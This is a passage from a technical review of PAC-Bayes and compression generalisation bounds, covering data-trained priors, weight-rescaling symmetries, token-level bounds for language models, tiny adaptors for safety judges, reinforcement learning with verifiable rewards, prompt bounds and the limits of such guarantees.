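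The random-label run shows that the optimisation can miss better posteriors. Leaving the posterior equal to the prior would have given a bound just above 50%. The optimiser instead stopped at a posterior with 11% training error and a divergence from the prior so large that the bound was vacuous.

### Priors trained on part of the data

The prior can depend on data, but not on the data used to evaluate the bound. Researchers can therefore split the training set in two, train a network on the first part, and centre the prior on the result. They then train the posterior on all the data and evaluate the bound on the second part only. The posterior starts close to a good solution, so its divergence from the prior can be tiny.

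In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) compared such priors with random ones on the full ten-class MNIST task. They also replaced the training objective with one derived from a bound that is tighter at low error. The figures below are for networks trained with that objective.

| Network | Centre of the prior | KL per example, nats | Bound | Test error |
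|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 600 | Random weights | 0.138 | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 600 | Trained on half the data | 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | Random weights | 0.104 | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | Trained on half the data | 0.0001 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

With a random prior, minimising the bound keeps the posterior so close to its starting point that the network learns less. The test error was 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for the same fully connected network under ordinary training. Reducing the weight of the divergence during training lowered the error from 9.2% to 2.9% but raised the bound to 55%.

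The trained priors remove this conflict, but nearly all the learning then happens while training the prior. On MNIST, the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 2.0% when fully connected and 1.0% when convolutional. Training the posterior on all the data did not improve either figure at the reported precision.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then moved to CIFAR-10 and to convolutional networks with about 6, 10 and 13 million parameters.

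| Layers | Data used for the prior | KL per example, nats | Test error, centre of prior | Test error, posterior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.0089 | 25.2% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| 13 | 50% | 0.0042 | 19.1% | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.0053 | 16.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| 9 | 70% | 0.0026 | 21.7% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| 13 | 70% | 0.0015 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| 15 | 70% | 0.0028 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

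The bound improved as the networks grew, and the divergence did not consistently rise with the number of parameters. The divergence fell from 9 to 13 layers for all four training objectives and both ways of splitting the data. From 13 to 15 layers, it rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four. The team suggested that training moves the weights a shorter distance in a higher-dimensional space.

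The same bound can also be used to choose between training settings, since the penalty for choosing grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. In more than 600 MNIST runs, settings with lower bounds tended to have lower test errors. A search over 42 million combinations would add 17.6 nats, or 0.0006 nats per example with 30,000 examples.

### Why the divergence need not follow the number of weights

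*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best value over all posteriors depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior.

To see why, sort the hypotheses into groups with equal training error. Suppose a posterior gives 30% of its weight to the group with 2% error. How it divides that 30% among the group's members makes no difference to its average training error. But the division does affect the divergence, which is lowest when the posterior follows the prior's proportions within the group. Formally,

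KL(Q‖P) = KL between the two distributions of training error + average KL within the groups.

The best posterior makes the last term zero. The rest compares two distributions of the training error, which is a single number however many weights the network has. A larger network has a larger divergence only if its prior puts less mass on predictors with low training error.

This accounts for the CIFAR-10 results. The larger networks generalised better after training on the first part of the data, so their priors already had lower error on the second part, and there was less to gain from moving the posterior away from the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues stress that their experiments showed the larger priors generalising better, but their theory did not explain why. For priors that have seen no data, their analysis predicts a higher divergence if the extra weights raise the typical error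 under the prior, which would fit the slow rise in Dziugaite and Roy's table. Both explanations assume that the Gaussian posteriors are nearly as good as the best ones.

The bound depends on how much prior mass falls on the best predictors, so the average error under the prior is a poor guide to it. One of their examples has 500 training examples and two hypotheses, one with no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. A prior split evenly between them has an average error of 25% but gives a bound of 6.2%. A prior concentrated on one hypothesis with 10% error gives a bound of 15.5%.

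For a margin of 1.5% from 60,000 examples at 96.5% confidence, the published theorem requires the prior to put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. The simplest PAC-Bayes bound has a margin of √(K/(2n)) at the best t, where K is the divergence plus ln(1/δ), so a margin of 1.5% allows K to be at most 27 nats. The confidence level accounts for 3.4 nats, which leaves a divergence of at most 23.6 nats, or a prior mass of at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The published theorem is about ten times more lenient because its proof is not exact.

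Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider this a demanding condition. They imagine a prior whose predictors all sort the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters but label each cluster at random. A predictor drawn from this prior has every label correct with probability 10⁻²⁰, far below the threshold.

The threshold is this strict because the simplest bound is loose at low error. In the Seeger–Maurer form, the same prior gives a guarantee of about 0.09%, since guessing 20 labels takes only 46 nats. At zero training error, a prior mass of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ is enough for a guarantee of 1.5% in that form. The paper acknowledges that tighter bounds would require less mass. The theorem also covers this form, so the value of the best bound still depends only on the errors under the prior.

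A dataset with random labels would therefore get the same bound as one with true labels if the errors under the prior had the same distribution. So a good bound requires a prior that is chosen without using the labels but still favours the true ones over random ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a natural prior of this kind. In an infinitely wide network with random Gaussian weights, the output becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows.

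### Comparison with a plain test set

When the data are split, the second part could instead serve as a test set for the network trained on the first part. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the resulting test-set bound with the PAC-Bayes bound in 14 published cases, eight of them from the experiments above. They estimated the test-set bound from that network's reported test error and the number of examples in the second part. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases.

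| Task | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% prior | 21.3% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% prior | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Electricity prices (the exception) | 22.3% | 22.9% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison assumes 30,000 and 18,000 left-over images, but the experiments had 25,000 and 15,000. Correcting this slightly weakens the test-set bounds but doesn't reverse any of the results.

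The outcome is unsurprising when the posterior stays close to the prior, because if the two are equal, the Seeger–Maurer bound is a test-set bound with an extra ln(2√n) term. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) similarly describes the approach on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity.

One argument for PAC-Bayes is that its posterior learns from all the data, whereas a test-set bound covers a network trained on only half or 70% of it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the PAC-Bayes approach self-certified learning. In their experiments, using all the data improved accuracy slightly but weakened the guarantee. They trained the 13-layer network with a half-data prior on three objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. The objective that moved the posterior furthest from the prior reduced the test error from 19.1% to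 17.4%, but its bound was 27.4%. A test-set bound on the slightly worse network would have been about 20%. The team says that establishing self-certified learning would take tests on many more datasets and architectures, or a theory of when it works.

The comparison also doesn't apply to bounds with random priors. Dziugaite and Roy's prior used the labels only to set its width, so nobody can reinterpret their 16% bound as a test-set bound. The bound is loose but well below the 50% error of guessing. It follows from a measurable property of the trained network, namely that the training error stays low in a wide region around weights not far from the starting point.

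The theorem can be read as leaving open why accurate predictors have a large prior mass. If a bound depends only on that mass, an independent reason to expect it to be large would also explain the generalisation. The narrow-teacher theorem gives such a reason under restrictive conditions. Priors that favour compressible networks are another attempt to give one. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that these priors have given tight bounds without using the data, but they credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes.

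### Different weights, same function

The divergence between two distributions over weights can be much larger than the divergence between the distributions over functions that those weights compute. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it can greatly change the bound.

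For a single hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights both have posterior means and standard deviations of 1, the divergence from a standard Gaussian prior is 1 nat. The rescaling changes the mean and standard deviation to 10 for the incoming weight and 0.1 for the outgoing weight, which raises the divergence to 99 nats. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, point out that larger factors can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

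To fix this, they search for the rescaling that gives the lowest divergence. Rescaling doesn't change the posterior's distribution over functions, so the risk and training error stay the same. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all posteriors at once, so the search needs no extra confidence term. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the problem is convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors, so adjusting the units one at a time leads to the unique best solution.

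They tried this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected when the bound scales with the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

In the MNIST set-up, the standard deviation of every weight was fixed at 1 in the prior and 0.03 in the posterior. This difference alone adds 3.0 nats per weight to the divergence before rescaling, or 75,000 nats for the smallest network and 4.5 million for the largest. The divergence is again proportional to the number of parameters. For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, the divergence was less than 0.02 nats per weight because the optimisation could leave each unimportant weight close to its prior.

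Reordering hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. A prior centred on zero weights all orderings equally, and Dziugaite and Roy show that averaging the posterior over a set of equivalent orderings can lower the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For a layer of 600 units this is about 3,240 nats, which is large compared with the total divergence of 5,144, but they saw no feasible way to compute the saving. They instead centred their prior on the starting weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. SGD probably keeps most of the ordering created by the random start, so with this prior that ordering doesn't add to the divergence.

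Ideally, the bound would use the divergence between the two distributions over functions, which is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights. Rouchouse and colleagues consider it intractable. Even an intermediate version, based on the products of weights along each path through the network, has no usable formula, because products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian and different paths share weights.

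### Estimating the bound for the best posterior

When a bound computed with a Gaussian posterior is loose, it is unclear how much of the looseness comes from restricting the posterior to Gaussians and how much comes from the prior. Comparing Gaussian posteriors with the Gibbs posterior, which minimises the simplest bound for a given t, would separate the two. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) addresses this problem using the sampler that Izmailov and colleagues used on larger networks.

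Sampling the Gibbs posterior gives its training error, but the bound also needs its divergence from the prior. The identity that Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil used offers a way to estimate it. Let e(β) be the average training error of the Gibbs posterior at β = tn. Then

KL(G‖P) = (area under e from 0 to β) − β·e(β).

Samples at a series of temperatures trace the curve, starting from the prior at β = 0.

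Such an estimate is a guarantee only if its error can be bounded. A sampler that has not converged may give the wrong training error at any temperature, and the area adds up the errors from all of them. Bushnaq disputed that samplers converge for large networks. The Gaussian bounds are looser, but their divergence has an exact formula, and independent draws from the posterior give a rigorous limit on its training error.

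## What decides the bound for a language model, its parameters or its description length?

The Gaussian bounds cover networks with up to about 13 million weights. For language models, which can have thousands of times as many, researchers mostly base the bound on the length of a file that describes the trained model. The number of parameters then matters only if it makes the file longer. It does for a model trained from scratch, because the file has to include every weight. For a fine-tuned model, the file only has to record what fine-tuning changed, which can take fewer than 100 bits even if the model has eight billion parameters.

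### What the file has to contain

A compression bound is the Occam bound with a prior that favours short codes. For a trained model h whose code is |h| bits long, the complexity term is |h| ln 2 nats. In PAC-Bayes terms, the posterior puts all its probability on h, so the bound doesn't require sampling weights.

The bound requires a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Ordinary files don't form such a code, so the usual fix is to state the file's length first, which makes the description slightly longer. Wilson allows 2 ln|h| nats for this, where |h| is the file's length in bits. For a file of 10,000 bits, that adds 18 nats to 6,931.

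In theory, the best choice for |h| is the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. This choice corresponds to the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The shortest length can't be computed in general, but the size of any file that reproduces the model is an upper limit on it, and using an overestimate makes the bound looser but still valid.

The file must contain everything about the model that depended on the data. This includes the rounded weights, the scale factors for turning them back into real numbers, and any settings the researchers chose after looking at the results. Recording a choice among 1,000 settings takes only 10 bits. The program that rebuilds the model from the file adds nothing to the description length if the researchers fixed it before seeing the data.

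### Why the base model is free

A pretrained base model can be part of that program. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) stress in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that the prior has to be independent of the labelled sample used in the bound, but not of the sample's source. A base model may therefore already contain a great deal of information about the task, and only the adaptor, the set of changes made in fine-tuning, counts towards the bound's complexity term.

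The priors trained on half of an image dataset used the same principle, but training them left fewer labelled examples for the bound. Here, pretraining used other data, so all the labelled examples can count towards the bound.

The guarantee fails if the base model saw those labelled examples during pretraining. Lamb and colleagues used public benchmarks and say they know of no such overlap. Users of a base model with an undisclosed training set can't check for overlap.

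### From image classifiers to language models

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) traces the approach to Zhou and colleagues (2019), who measured a network's complexity by its code length. If training fewer parameters or rounding them shortens the code without reducing accuracy, the network should generalise well.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed the idea in three papers. In 2022, they combined the Solomonoff prior with training in a subspace, which lets the weights move in only a limited number of directions, and the file stores one number per direction. Wilson reports that they obtained an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Like the best Gaussian bounds, it relied on a prior trained on part of the data. Among networks large enough to fit the training set, the larger ones had similar training error to the smaller ones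 but compressed better.

The first of two papers in 2024, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each training document as one example, because the words within a document are not independent. This leaves few examples relative to the size of the model, as modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*). The 2024 paper's bounds were non-vacuous only after the models were compressed by a factor of more than 100, which badly damaged their performance. Wilson nevertheless uses the results to illustrate that large models can fit their data well and still compress to small files.

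The second 2024 paper counted tokens instead, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. A document can contain thousands of tokens, so the bound requires much less compression. Wilson credits this paper with bounds for models with billions of parameters, and cites both this paper and the 2022 paper as evidence that bounds can tighten as the number of parameters grows.

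### A bound for models trained from scratch

Finzi and colleagues improved the token-level bound and examined how it changes with model size. Given the preceding text, the difference between the model's loss on each token and its expected loss averages zero, even though the tokens depend on one another. Sums of these differences, called martingales, stay close to zero much as sums of independent terms do.

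This bound limits the model's average loss on the training contexts, with each next token redrawn from the true distribution. It doesn't directly limit the loss on new documents, because their contexts would also be new.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. It has no upper limit, so Finzi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. They also round each parameter to b bits. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

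risk of the rounded, mixed model ≤ training loss of the original + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + rounding gap,

where C = (N/D)·b ln 2, apart from a negligible confidence term. C is the description length in nats per training token.

Σ measures how erratic the loss is by comparing the loss on each token with the expected loss under the model's predicted probabilities. The rounding gap is the increase in training loss caused by storing the parameters in b bits.

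The ratio N/D is roughly constant for models that make the best use of a given amount of computation. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws that Finzi and colleagues use, these models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With four bits per parameter, C is then 0.139 for a model of any size. The table shows the results for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The Σ row uses the curve Finzi and colleagues fitted to their measurements.

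| Term | Size, nats per token | As the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.50 | Stays the same |
| √(2C), the cost of mixing in a uniform guess | 0.53 | Stays the same |
| Σ√C | 0.28 at 70 million parameters, 0.14 at 1 billion | Falls towards 0.10 |
| Rounding gap | A fraction of a nat | Falls |

Finzi and colleagues measured these terms on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data and intermediate versions. For each size, they chose the version trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They dropped the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding method failed on it.

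Both falling terms have plausible explanations. Larger models make more confident and accurate predictions, so their losses vary less around the values expected under their own predictions. This variation can't fall to zero because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Larger models also tolerate rounding better. Finzi and colleagues show that this should happen if the loss is nearly flat in most directions around the trained weights, and their curvature measurements broadly agree. They don't explain why the curvature has this pattern, and the rounding method in their argument is too slow to run on real models.

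The two constant terms add up to 2.0 nats, about as much as the models' training loss. For a model with a billion parameters, the limit on the loss is therefore about 4.2 nats. This is well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing, so the bound is not vacuous. But a loss of 4.2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 67 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for a loss of 2 nats.

The leading term of the earlier token-level bound, ln V·√(C/2), is 2.8 nats here. Finzi and colleagues reduced it to 1.5 nats by using the variation of the losses instead of only their range. The Seeger–Maurer bound makes the same kind of gain over McAllester's when the training error is low.

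If the number of bits per parameter is fixed, scale reduces only the smaller terms, and the larger ones depend on the number of parameters per token. Training on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would reduce the two constant terms from 2.0 to 0.32 nats.

### Do larger models need fewer bits per parameter?

Four bits per parameter may overstate how much a large model has learned. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a model from its training curve. In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token using a code based on the network's predictions, which takes as many nats as the network's loss on that token. Both then train their networks on the token, and they repeat this for the rest of the dataset. At the end, the receiver has the data and an exact copy of the trained model, and the total number of nats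 sent is the area under the training curve.

Most of that code length encodes the data. Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of bits needed to send the data using the final model, and attribute the rest to the model. This remainder is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Since the loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, the area grows more slowly than the dataset.

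For the Pythia models, the estimate was roughly 600,000·√N bits. At a billion parameters this is 19 bits per parameter, nearly five times as many as storing each parameter in four bits. The two methods would need the same number of bits at a little over 20 billion parameters. At a trillion, the formula gives 0.6 bits per parameter, and the two constant terms in the bound would shrink to about 0.4 nats. These figures are a long extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters. The fitted exponent of 0.5 is also uncertain by 0.1, and an error of that size would change the result by a factor of two for every thousandfold increase in model size.

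The subtraction also isn't rigorous, because it requires a lower limit on the code length of the data, and the final model's loss gives only an upper limit. If a shorter code for the data exists, the model contains more information than estimated. Without the subtraction, the scheme is a valid way to describe the model, but it uses at least 2 nats per token, and C ln V alone would then exceed 21 nats. So this part of the work supports the idea that large models are more compressible, but doesn't give a guarantee for them.

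Wilson makes the stronger claim that, after training, a larger network can often be compressed into a smaller file than a smaller network can. If so, adding parameters can tighten the bound both by lowering the training error and by shortening the description. He cites a 2020 study by Maddox and colleagues in which the loss curved sharply in fewer directions for larger trained networks. He also cites work by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models tend to generate simpler sequences.

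His explanation is that extra parameters greatly increase the volume of flat regions, which are easy to describe because the weights there need little precision. He calls the full reason an open question. Experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues give this explanation only limited support, because widening a small network improved the accuracy of randomly sampled solutions only slightly.

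The two papers can both be right because they compare different things. Wilson's examples mostly concern larger networks trained on the same data, where a shorter file directly tightens the bound. In the setting Finzi and colleagues studied, the data grow with the model. The bound can then still improve even if the file gets longer, as long as the file grows more slowly than the dataset.

### Safety judges with an 80-bit adaptor

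Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test of whether model size or description length matters, because researchers can change one without changing the other. Lamb and colleagues did this for safety judges, language models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They used five judges, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks.

The standard fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the base model and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. The resulting files are small by the standards of language models but far too long for a non-vacuous bound, and LoRA's bounds were vacuous in every case. On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, the files took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. With about 300,000 examples, even the shortest comes to 2.7 bits per example.

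More compact methods use the base model's weights to fix in advance which directions the adaptor can move in. The most compact one that Lamb and colleagues tested trains as few as one number per layer. That number sets how far all of the layer's matrices move along fixed random combinations of those directions. Their version, LoRA-GT, also shares one scale factor across all layers.

For a judge with 32 layers, one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits and the shared scale takes 16, for a total of 80. With a separate 16-bit scale for each layer, the total would be 576 bits, 512 of them for the scales.

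The smallest benchmark, Egida, has 792 training examples. If the judge with the 80-bit adaptor made no mistakes on them, the bound on its error rate would be 8.4% at δ = 0.05. Stating the length of the code adds 11 bits, which makes the description 91 bits, or 63 nats. The confidence term adds 6.7 nats. Dividing the total by 792 gives 0.088, and the bound is 1 − e^(−0.088). The simpler finite-class formula, without the extra terms, gives 7.4%. With 576 bits instead of 80, the first calculation would give 41%.

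The real judges made mistakes, which raise the bound substantially at this sample size. With 15% training error, the bound for the same 80 bits is about 34%. The table shows the bounds that Lamb and colleagues reported for LoRA-GT, which include a few extra bits for choosing the best settings.

| Judge | Parameters | Egida (792 examples) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
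|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 36.7% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 39.5% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 36.1% | 29.8% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 38.2% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 36.0% | 26.5% | 17.8% | 16.9% |

The largest Qwen3Guard model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their bounds differ by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. Changing the adaptor has a much larger effect. On BeaverTails, switching from LoRA to LoRA-GT lowered the bound from 100% to between 16.9% and 22.6%, but raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Across five judges, four benchmarks and two loss functions, ranking the adaptors by code length gave the same order as ranking them by bound in 39 of 40 cases.

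Part of this pattern is built in, because the formula contains the adaptor's length but not the size of the base model, and LoRA-GT's length depends on the number of layers, which was at most 36. The experiment also showed that such tiny adaptors still produced usable judges, and that a model with 0.6 billion parameters was large enough for this. If only the largest judges had worked with short adaptors, model size would have affected the bound through the training error.

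The best precision depended on the amount of data. On the two small benchmarks, two bits per number usually gave the best bounds, because saving bits tightened the bound more than the lost accuracy loosened it. On the two large benchmarks, four bits gave better bounds on average.

Lamb and colleagues also compared their compression bounds with ordinary validation bounds, which require holding back labelled examples from training. On the two small benchmarks, the validation bounds became tighter than the compression bounds once the team held back about 10% of the data (roughly 80 examples for Egida). On Aegis, 1% was enough. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within three points of each other. The compression bound was clearly better only when the validation set was very small.

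Each bound also applies to only one source of prompts and responses. The BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B, for example, so that bound doesn't apply to a judge that monitors a different model. Recomputing it requires a new labelled sample of that model's responses.

### Random answers and verifiable rewards

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied the same approach to models that learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. For instance, the model writes a solution to a mathematical problem, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct.

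A language model chooses its tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The distribution of answers also depends on the model, but the proofs require a source of randomness that is the same for every hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues solve this with the standard Gumbel-max trick. Before the model generates each token, they draw a random number from a fixed Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary. They add each number to the model's score for that token and pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. All the randomness is in the added numbers, which don't depend on the model, so once those numbers are fixed, the prompt and the model determine the answer.

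An example then consists of a prompt and a table of random numbers, and the usual proof applies. For rewards between 0 and 1, n training prompts and k answers per prompt, the expected reward is, with probability at least 1−δ, at least

average training reward − (1 + 1/√k)·√( (|h| ln 2 + 2 ln|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The 1 accounts for the limited number of prompts, and the 1/√k accounts for the limited number of answers per prompt. The second term is easy to reduce because generating more answers takes only computing time. Zhu and colleagues used 64 answers per prompt, so this term adds one eighth to the penalty.

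Their training method relies on the fact that the bound doesn't depend on how h was found. They first trained a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA adaptor, whose description is much too long for a useful bound. A "student" with a tiny adaptor then learned to imitate the teacher, getting feedback on every token it wrote instead of one reward per answer. Finally, they rounded each number in the student's adaptor to one of five levels. The student's adaptor was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance.

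With Qwen3.5-4B, a base model with four billion parameters, the method gave non-vacuous bounds in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. A guarantee above the base model's accuracy is evidence that training taught the student something that carries over to new problems.

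The penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points in the first three domains, which have between 439,000 and 505,000 training prompts. In mathematics, this corresponds to a file of roughly 7,400 bits, or about a kilobyte. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues estimated the training reward from 4,096 prompts, which adds a separate penalty of 2.2 points. The database task has 2.5 million prompts, so the penalty for a file of the same length would be only about 3 points.

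They also tested whether using a smaller base model would improve the bound as much as shortening the adaptor's code. A model with two billion parameters and the smallest standard LoRA adaptor had bounds only slightly above random guessing and below the accuracy of its own base model. Halving the number of parameters improved the bound far less than shortening the adaptor. The bound also depended on the training method, and training the tiny adaptor directly by trial and error, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by an average of 15%.

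### Prompts as hypotheses

A user can also adapt a language model without changing its weights by searching for a better prompt. The hypothesis is then the text of the prompt, and a language model can supply the prior. The complexity term in the bound is the negative logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the prompt, so it is smaller for natural-sounding prompts. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that the bounds were often within a few points of the test error, but only with plenty of data.

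Madras and colleagues tried to make the bounds useful with 150 to 300 examples. They described the task, detecting hate speech in online comments, to the model that supplies the prior before it assigned probabilities to prompts. Under a prior with no description, the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a negative log-probability of 39.6 nats. This falls to 26.9 nats when the prior starts from a sentence explaining that the text is a prompt for detecting hate speech.

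They then used an automatic search to find the prompt with the lowest bound.

| What the search minimised | Prior | Cost, nats | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bound | No description | 44.5 | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| The bound | Task description | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Training error only | Task description | 83.3 | 14.1% | vacuous |

The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?". The search that considered only training error produced a long sentence listing protected characteristics, which fitted the training examples better but had nearly five times the description length. The longer prompt's test error was slightly higher, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that prompts with shorter descriptions generalise better.

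The error bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence is barely better than a coin toss, and the actual error was 11.2%. The result is still informative about model size, because the calculation doesn't use the number of parameters in the model that reads the prompt. The model that supplies the prior affects the bound only through the probability it gives to the chosen prompt.

The team also tried a prior tuned to favour prompts from an earlier search on the same task. Such a prior is valid only if the bound leaves out the examples that influenced it.

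### Which model does the bound cover?

A compression bound applies only to the model that the compressed file describes. This is fine for a safety judge if its operator deploys the rounded adaptor. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the bound covers the student, not the more accurate teacher. The bound for pretrained models covers a mixture, used in the proof, that nobody would deploy because, with four bits per parameter, it gives about 12% of its probability to tokens picked uniformly from the vocabulary.

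Bazinet and colleagues propose a way to transfer a guarantee to the original model. They call the compressed model a surrogate. Whenever the original makes a mistake, either the surrogate makes a mistake too or the two models disagree. Therefore

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

A compression bound limits the first term. Estimating the second term requires only unlabelled examples that neither model trained on, because we can check whether two models agree without knowing the right answer. The original model can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

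The table shows results for two image classifiers, with surrogates whose adaptors took 30 to 40 bytes. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, test error | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Surrogate, bound | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| Original, test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Original, bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |

The method works well when the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the original, which is not the case on CIFAR-10. If the surrogate is wrong on 15.0% of images and the original on 5.8%, they must disagree on at least 9.2%, mostly because the original is right where the surrogate is wrong. The inequality adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, which counts some of the surrogate's mistakes twice and gives a bound of at least 24%, however much data is available. The bound gets worse as the original's accuracy advantage over the surrogate grows.

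The adaptors also contributed little to the compressed surrogates. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the base network on half of the training set, and the adaptor then improved it only marginally, if at all. The tightest bound for the original network, 17.4%, came from a surrogate with no complexity term, which they trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest.

The surrogate method is useful mainly when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. On CIFAR-10, the team used about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If they had instead used the labels of those images to test the original model, and found its error rate of 5.8%, they could have obtained an ordinary test-set bound of about 6.6% without the surrogate.

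The team also tested two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, although their test losses were almost the same (0.012 and 0.010). GPT-2 is about twice as large as DistilBERT, but both surrogates had adaptors of about two kilobytes. The bounds differed because GPT-2's surrogate had more than twice the loss of DistilBERT's.

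Disagreement bounds are much tighter for ordinary rounding. When Bazinet and colleagues rounded the two language models to four bits per weight, the best versions had a disagreement bound of about 2%. An operator can be confident that these versions will classify new reviews almost as accurately as the originals. But the disagreement bound doesn't limit the error of either model, and four bits per weight is far too long a description for a useful compression bound on this task.

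None of these experiments covers text generation, where two good models can write different but equally acceptable answers. Bazinet and colleagues suggest that the token-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues might allow an extension to text generation, but leave it to future work.

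## What can these bounds not show?

A PAC-Bayes bound is small only if the learned distribution stays close to a prior chosen before seeing the data. For some easily learned problems, no learner can meet this condition for every source of data. No theorem determines which prior to choose. Even a tight bound covers only the average error on data from the same source as the training data.

### Thresholds on a line

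Suppose the objects are the whole numbers from 1 to N, and each rule labels the numbers up to some threshold negative and the rest positive. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. The rules can give any single number either label, but they can't label two numbers in every possible way, because no rule labels the smaller one positive and the larger one negative.

Any threshold that fits the training examples makes mistakes only on numbers between itself and the true threshold, and no training example can lie there. Its risk exceeds ε only if all n examples miss a stretch of probability ε just above or just below the true threshold, which happens with probability at most 2e^(−εn). With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the risk is therefore at most 0.37%, whatever the class size N. The finite-class bound grows with ln N, and for N = 2⁶⁴ it is 4.7%.

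A PAC-Bayes bound can have the same weakness. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over 2⁶⁴ numbers, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner puts its threshold at the largest negative example. The learner's threshold varies so much from sample to sample that its average divergence from any prior is at least 38 nats, and the Seeger–Maurer bound is about 4.5%. If the examples are real numbers instead, the average divergence is infinite.

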